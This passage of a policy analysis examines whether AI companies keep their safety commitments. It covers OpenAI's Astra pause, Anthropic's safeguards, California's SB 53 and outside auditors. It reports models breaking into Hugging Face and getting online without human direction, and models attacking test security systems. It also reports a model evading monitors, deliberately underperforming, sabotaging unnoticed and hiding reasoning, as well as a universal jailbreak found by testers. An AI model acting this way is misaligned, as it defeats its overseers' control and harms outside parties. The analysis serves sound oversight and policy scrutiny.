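The commitments were too general to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 narrower indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

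The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. On weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 possible points (three indicators for each of 16 companies).

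The other 11 companies may still have protected their weights. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with a good programme for catching disloyal employees has a reason not to describe it publicly. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

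Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. A web page about an insider-threat programme could earn a point even if the programme had never caught anyone. Large companies have more people to write such pages, which may explain part of the Forum members' lead. So the 83% is best read as the share of indicators for which OpenAI had published evidence.

The study can't show whether the promises caused the conduct, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They used an AI search tool to find more evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before any of them signed. A scheme launched in March 2023 to reward people for reporting flaws could have counted towards a promise made in July. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.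 That would help, although companies would be describing their own motives.

### Late frameworks and system cards

Promises to publish are easier to check because anyone can compare the publication date with the deadline. The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise.

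That is a strict test, and it groups very different failures together. Meta had published a framework that the group considered incomplete, while Mistral had published none and still had none ten months later, according to METR. xAI was between the two. It presented a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and published the finished framework in August.

The publication dates are also fairly good evidence that the promise had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. This timing is hard to explain without the deadline, though the companies might eventually have written frameworks anyway. The dates don't show whether the frameworks lowered any risk, since a company can meet a publishing deadline by writing down what it already does.

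System cards have been late too. The White House commitments included publishing a report for every significant new public release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental, but that is a weak justification because people were already using the model without the information a card is meant to give them. Google clearly disclosed its test results late, though it may have finished the tests before the release and taken three weeks to write them up.

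### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

A more serious complaint concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls and protection against misuse, as well as safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

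OpenAI had conceded much of the factual case in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the event, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The main dispute is therefore whether the requirement applied to this model.

OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. The requirement is in a table of risks and safeguards. The risk column mentions long-range autonomy when explaining how a model might escape OpenAI's controls, but the safeguard column does not list it as a condition. Nathan Calvin,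 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping control, and requiring them for a model too limited to do so would achieve little. But this defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

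The system card's evidence on autonomy was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular. But American government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI thought its results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it went without the misalignment safeguards because it hadn't found enough evidence of autonomy.

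On the plain wording, OpenAI probably broke its framework. On its own reading it complied only if an assumption it couldn't properly test was true. A company that finds its rule unclear can amend the rule before releasing the model, and OpenAI instead explained what it had meant in the system card. Version 2 still has the disputed wording. (California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.)

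Compliance might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in five months later. The models involved had apparently worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, took this as proof that OpenAI now needed the safeguards. But these were different models, and they were taking a test rather than working for staff, so a safeguard limited to internal deployment could have left the test unmonitored.

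OpenAI did install safeguards against misuse, but they were still fairly easy to get past. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests. Given 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden hacking requests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would need to be only about 0.75%, since 1 − 0.9925<sup>200</sup> is roughly 0.78. OpenAI accepted the remaining risk partly because its monitoring should catch people who keep trying, which is reasonable if it catches them long before the 200th attempt.

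The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern: when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". Its list of cases is useful, but it can't show how often companies keep their promises, because a group that looks for violations will mostly find violations. Companies' own announcements can't show this either, because companies are more likely to announce a delayed release than a skipped test.

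### Anthropic's stronger protections in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold for help with weapons unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. The company added classifiers for biological and chemical weapons and tightened protection of the model's weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

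The framework required these safeguards, and there is a good case that it also caused Anthropic to adopt them. No law required them, no recent accident had embarrassed the company, and Anthropic had specified what would trigger them well before it had the model. The classifiers use computing power and annoy some legitimate scientists. Without the policy, Anthropic might have introduced the classifiers anyway, since it had been developing them for some time, but it probably would not have introduced all the safeguards on the day of a major release.

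Anthropic may also have changed its framework to suit its plans, rather than the other way round, since it had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier. OpenAI soon introduced similar protections. In June 2025, it outlined the protections it was preparing as its models approached its own High level for biology, and it then released ChatGPT agent with a two-stage monitor that could block dangerous answers. Both companies may have been following their frameworks, or they may equally have been reacting to the same advance in their models, in which case each might have acted without a written rule.

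The absence of attacks doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. In the invented example of Heron, an unprotected model led to one extra biological attack per decade, so any given year would have about a 90% chance of no such attack even without filters. The evidence has to come from attempts to break the safeguards, which show that filters make an attack slower and harder but not impossible.

### Whether Astra reached the Critical level

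OpenAI's restraint in August 2026 is harder to interpret, partly because accounts differ on how dangerous Astra was. Constantin wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had concluded that Astra "may have reached" the Critical level for hacking, but in the article's summary, the model "neared" that level. OpenAI had not yet decided at that point. On 7 August it could not rule the level out, and on 1 September it announced that it now believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the released model, GPT-6 Astra, confirms the rating.

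OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert testing. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and on the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

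OpenAI's rating is probably right. The framework refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the published examples concern a browser, an operating system and V8, but the framework has a second route to Critical that requires new attack strategies rather than many targets. OpenAI also had little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that restricted its own work, apart from the publicity that comes with a very capable model.

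### What OpenAI paused, and why

People often speak of "the pause", but OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | To strengthen its research systems and widen monitoring |
| 7 August | Stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
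| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | To test safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

Fortune (2026) made the same distinction between the first two rows, attributing the training pause to the incident and the further security restrictions to the evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

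The framework did not require the two-week pause under OpenAI's own ratings. The duty to "halt further development" applies at the Critical level, and OpenAI had given a lower rating, High, to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has also said that Astra had no part in the break-in. Several experts argued in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the duty applied anyway. The models had found and used a previously unknown flaw and attacked another company without human direction, which resembles the definition of Critical.

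OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the definition. It later described Astra as the first model it placed at that level, so it evidently thinks these models did not. Johnston believed they did, but admitted that the wording leaves room for dispute. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. One successful break-in also doesn't establish that a model could get into many well-protected systems. The experts had a plausible case, but they couldn't prove it from what OpenAI had published.

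OpenAI would probably have paused after the break-in even without a framework. The victim was an outside company, the public was alarmed, and the same failure could have happened again the next day. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests that its response did not come from the existing rules.

The restrictions of 7 August are more closely connected to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. That is broadly correct, but the framework requires a halt to "further development", and OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. The requirement is also weaker than Axios' description in one respect, because the halt lasts only until the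 company has "specified" adequate standards, which it could do in a document without installing anything. OpenAI went further than that by moving jobs to more secure systems before restarting them. It also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the level.

The framework probably affected what happened that week. Astra itself had harmed nobody, and OpenAI based the restrictions on test results and expert assessments. It announced them the day after it reached its conclusion, and it applied extra monitoring to all use of Astra with tools from the same date. But it made these decisions within weeks of an embarrassing accident, when its security staff would have been cautious about any strong hacking model. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is clearer evidence that a framework can change conduct, because no recent accident could explain it.

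### Whether the pause made Astra safer

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor, Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

The company also built tests from the task that had led to the break-in. It gave models the hardest hacking problems, with the tempting alternative of attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, and some of the gain may come from training methods it would have used without a pause.

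Monitoring is a weaker safeguard for Astra than for Sol. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. But the company relies on monitoring in case a model's alignment fails, which is when a model might try to evade it.

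On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, another agent got online despite the improvements to the research systems. Monitoring caught it quickly, which it had not done in July, but one of the main purposes of the improvements had been to keep models offline.

The delay also hindered defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI released the model in stages to reduce the risk. A limited set of organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough to find an obvious fault, but hardly enough for defenders to repair many of the flaws that a model like Astra can find. The separate limits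 on its strongest hacking abilities probably do more to protect defenders.

### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google held back more than OpenAI did. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's safety report on the model, which followed in October, covers tests by independent testers for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

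Google DeepMind's framework requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, so Google could comply by giving a dangerous model to a small group or by giving it to everyone behind strong enough filters. The framework may have ruled out an unprotected public release without determining which of these options Google chose.

Google may also have had other reasons for the choice. OpenAI had released Astra in stages less than four weeks earlier, which set a recent precedent for a cautious launch. Hacking by AI models had been in the news since July, and a company may also restrict a new model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. Google's safety concerns may still have been sincere, but these other possible reasons make it hard to tell how much the framework affected the decision.

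Restricting access lowers the risk of misuse, since vetted organisations are less likely to attack anyone and easier to trace if they do. It does much less to reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights or of a model acting on its own inside Google. The benefit to the public also depends on which other models are available. An attacker denied access to Argon could still try Astra, which OpenAI had by then planned to offer to ordinary paying customers, though without its strongest hacking abilities.

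Google could make its reasons easier to check by naming the test result that kept Argon from the public and the change that would allow a wider release. If it released the model more widely after fixing that weakness, outsiders would have good evidence that its rules had shaped the decision. A commercial explanation would look more likely if the safeguards and test results had not changed.

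## What laws and outside audits add

Outsiders can't tell why Google held Argon back, because Google chooses how much to explain. A law can limit that choice, but even laws that look alike differ in how much they limit it.

### Four kinds of obligation

Suppose Heron 2's developer has committed in its framework to having outside testers make 3,000 attempts to get past the biological filters before any release. A week before launch, the testers have made 400 attempts and the company wants to stop there.

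A company can stop following a voluntary safety framework without breaking any law, though critics will complain and some customers may leave.

A legal duty to publish a framework does little to make a company follow it, because the company can meet that duty by posting a framework on its website and then ignore it.

If a company has a duty to follow its own framework, stopping at 400 is a violation. It must finish the testing or amend the document. However, the company chose the required number itself, and it could have written "appropriate testing" instead.

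If a company must meet an outside standard, a regulator or standards body decides how many attempts are necessary, say 3,000, and the company can't change the number when it becomes inconvenient. The number may be wrong, though, and a regulator usually takes longer than a company to correct a mistake.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. A California Assembly committee described the new bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

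*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text of California's SB 53. Under the law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, weight security, internal use and outside assessment. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries.

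Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Its terms are close to those of California's law, with higher fines for repeated violations and a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did, must still show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other means.

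Signatories to the Code write their own frameworks and set their own thresholds, but they must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but as a signatory Anthropic must still assess them under the Code. The Code also requires outside evaluators in most cases.

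| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of obligation | Publish and follow one's own framework | Publish and follow one's own framework | Reduce systemic risks; the Code sets the risks and much of the process |
| Models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup>; the Commission can add others |
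| Full duties apply to | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Any company that offers such a model in the EU |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
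| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

There has been little enforcement so far. New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months. California had apparently collected no penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its attorney general would not discuss the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI is at an early stage. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so private plaintiffs need another law. The class action over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, alleges computer fraud, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

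SB 53 also has a loophole, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Read literally, this would let Heron 2's developer cut the 3,000 attempts to 400, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

### Models below the computing threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that many of its models may fall outside SB 53. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some used far fewer.

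California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its limit, as well as the original training run. McCandlish's figure includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to be below the limit.

This doesn't release Anthropic from the law. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the limit, even if they never released it. Anthropic said only "most", so it may have trained such a model. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more. If Anthropic had never started a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SB 53 would not apply to it, however dangerous its models were.

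Assuming that Anthropic is a frontier developer, most of the duties still depend on the size of the individual model.

| Duty in SB 53 | Does it apply to the company's models below 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|
| Have a framework that covers the model | No |
| Publish a risk summary at release | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
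| Make no misleading statement about following the framework | Probably |
| Protect staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes |

The last row differs from the others because the section on whistleblowers refers to "foundation models", which have no minimum size. An engineer at Anthropic who warned the attorney general about a small Claude model would have legal protection, but the company would not have to report an accident involving the same model.

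It is less clear whether a company must follow its framework for a model that the framework didn't legally have to cover. Anthropic's policy promises Risk Reports on all its public models. SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which seems to include that promise. But the law defines such a framework as a way to manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks from models above the limit. A company could argue that its promises about smaller models are voluntary extras, and no court has yet decided this.

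Counting operations this way also produces some odd results. Suppose Heron 2 used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its original training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so SB 53 doesn't cover it. An update that adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would bring the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would then apply even if the update changed little. But if the developer instead trained a new, better model from scratch with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the count would start again and the new model wouldn't be covered. The law also doesn't mention the computing that a larger model uses to write training material for a smaller one, so a small model could learn a great deal from a covered model without being covered itself.

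The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the omission a mistake. McCandlish blames the computing threshold. A lower threshold might not have been enough, though, because a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable case is a model deceiving its own developer to get past its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a model can break through a network barrier without deceiving anyone.

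The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in October 2025 that more efficient training could produce dangerous models under the limit. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most. The limit would match the European figure and cover many of the missing models, but probably not for long. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and fall below the new limit a few weeks later.

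Outsiders also have trouble telling which models a computing threshold covers. Developers usually keep secret how much computing went into their models, and McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures. A watchdog relying on those estimates would have assumed that SB 53 covered models that it didn't. The state's review has to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition, and the present one is hard for them to verify.

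A measure of ability might stay useful for longer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He considers it an excellent research tool, but it doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack.

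A simpler repair would be to keep the computing limit for deciding which companies the law covers, but apply the duties to any of their models about as capable as the ones above the limit. Meta's framework already has a rule of this kind. Companies would have to compare their own models, which they already do, and training a model more efficiently would no longer exempt it from the law.

### The White House accord

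The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an agreement at the White House. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, and to bring in outside assessors. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review internal progress reports.

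On 3 December the White House added deadlines to the accord. The six companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it much easier to check whether a company has complied, for example by hiring an auditor on time. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might apply, which is slightly awkward, but they will probably need that month to learn how the company works.

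No penalty follows automatically if a signatory misses a deadline. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that normally acts against companies for misleading consumers. The administration could publicly criticise a company or favour its rivals for contracts, but it has not promised to do either.

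If Heron 2's developer signed the accord and copied its terms into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine the company for breaking them. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to leave those terms out of the framework.

The deadline for auditors may change little for some signatories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was already working with several outside assessors. The accord probably matters more for signatories that have had little outside assessment.

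### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation to write standards for the industry. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that an American body should test the most powerful models before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, since the body would need expensive computing and highly paid staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

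FINRA is a private organisation, but the law gives it much of its power. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hope to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would then have neither the membership requirement that stops brokers from leaving FINRA nor the government approval that stops them from writing rules to suit themselves.

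Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone. Cohere competes with these companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable. A rule requiring a $20 million testing programme before each release, for example, would cost Google very little but might keep a smaller company out of the market, even if its drafters cared only about safety.

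Even without legal power, the body could settle questions that no company has much reason to settle alone, such as which baseline a biological trial should use. It would also write rules that no single member could change just before a launch, provided that members can't leave freely. The founders could give it some independence by committing several years of funding in advance and giving outsiders most of the votes.

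### How much an auditor can see

A standard is less useful without evidence that developers have met it, and SB 53 requires little such evidence. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how far they took part, but it can lawfully report that they took no part. How much assessors can see has depended on what each company allows.

In the most limited arrangement, outside evaluators get the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to place its own staff inside companies, so it stands to gain from this argument. But it is clearly right about the break-in, because no test of a finished product could have revealed that OpenAI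 was not monitoring a research model in July.

Assessors learn more if they can read internal documents. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it saw drafts with and without redactions and asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed as a result. For a later review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This access lets an assessor test the company's argument, but the company writes the documents, so they won't include a danger that no employee has noticed.

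Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't block publication, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

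Unlike document review, an employee's level of access lets assessors choose what to look at. Suppose Heron 2's developer has 1,000 training jobs and has accidentally left ten of them unmonitored. If the company gives assessors the records of 50 jobs chosen at random, they have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. With an employee's access, they could search the full list and find all ten in an afternoon.

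What outside auditors find may not reach the public, however. METR published its first results under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential material that might help its rivals make faster progress. That is a legitimate reason, and METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the assessment was about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the best evidence for that will usually be information that rivals would want. Redaction categories that may sound narrow therefore removed most of the supporting evidence. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted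 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

So it matters a good deal whether METR is independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and also argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

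METR later disagreed publicly with its host about the threshold for automated research, which answers part of this criticism, since an assessor that only wanted to please its host would hardly have done that. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its disagreement with a release but can't delay the release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them.

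Using several assessors should reduce the dependence on one group's friendships. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that assessors should not own shares in the company they examine. But Accenture has a commercial partnership to bring Claude to its own clients, so it may find it harder than a non-profit to publish bad news. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody else can give a second opinion if only one team has seen the evidence and the work can't be repeated.

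Two new California laws begin to address auditors' independence. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813 sets up a system for organisations that verify the safety of AI models. Neither law would by itself give an auditor the power to stop a release.

SB 53's protection for employees also doesn't cover disclosures to outside assessors. It covers safety staff who take a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is accurate, and the problem was how he talked to METR, this part of the law would probably not have protected those conversations. Extending it to disclosures to approved assessors would be a small amendment.

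### Whether enforcing self-written rules rewards vague ones

Requiring companies to follow their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to make 3,000 attempts to get past its filters, a rival promises "appropriate testing", and both stop at 400. Under SB 53, the first could owe up to $1 million and the second nothing, so the first company's lawyers would have good reason to advise deleting the number.

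There are some signs that the law is making frameworks less exact. xAI removed its two numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, and in December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents make it easier to argue that the more ambitious promises are not legally binding. This evidence is only suggestive, since xAI's limits were poor measures and it may have dropped them for that reason. The Future of Life Institute also found that some companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so the law may well be making frameworks both longer and less exact.

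The $1 million penalty may be too small to do much to discourage companies from making firm promises, since it is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties. But then it would also do little to stop them from breaking those promises. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to word its framework cautiously. However, the Commission can also object that a vague framework doesn't do enough to reduce the risk.

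Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it as a first step. AEI argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly describes a plan to gather evidence before regulating further. The longest version of this argument is by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law. Companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks it. Ziosi and colleagues say plainly that SB 53 should not be the last word, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

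This is a fair defence of starting with disclosure, but a less convincing answer to the objection, because a vague framework produces little evidence to learn from. For example, a company that promises only "appropriate testing" will probably just report that its testing was appropriate.

SB 53 may already discourage vague frameworks. The attorney general can penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a compliant framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. A framework that leaves everything to "an overall judgment", as xAI's now does for its release decisions, arguably doesn't describe a threshold at all. If the attorney general won a case on those grounds, vague drafting would become a legal risk too. Nobody knows whether a court would agree, and the law gives no agency an explicit power to reject a framework for being too vague.

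The more reliable remedy is a minimum standard that companies don't write themselves. California published recommendations for one on 18 November 2026, and the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals, and federal law could override them, as it could SB 53.

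A baseline can be badly chosen, as xAI's limit on lying was. The state could reduce that risk by starting with rules on governance and disclosure, which require little new scientific research.

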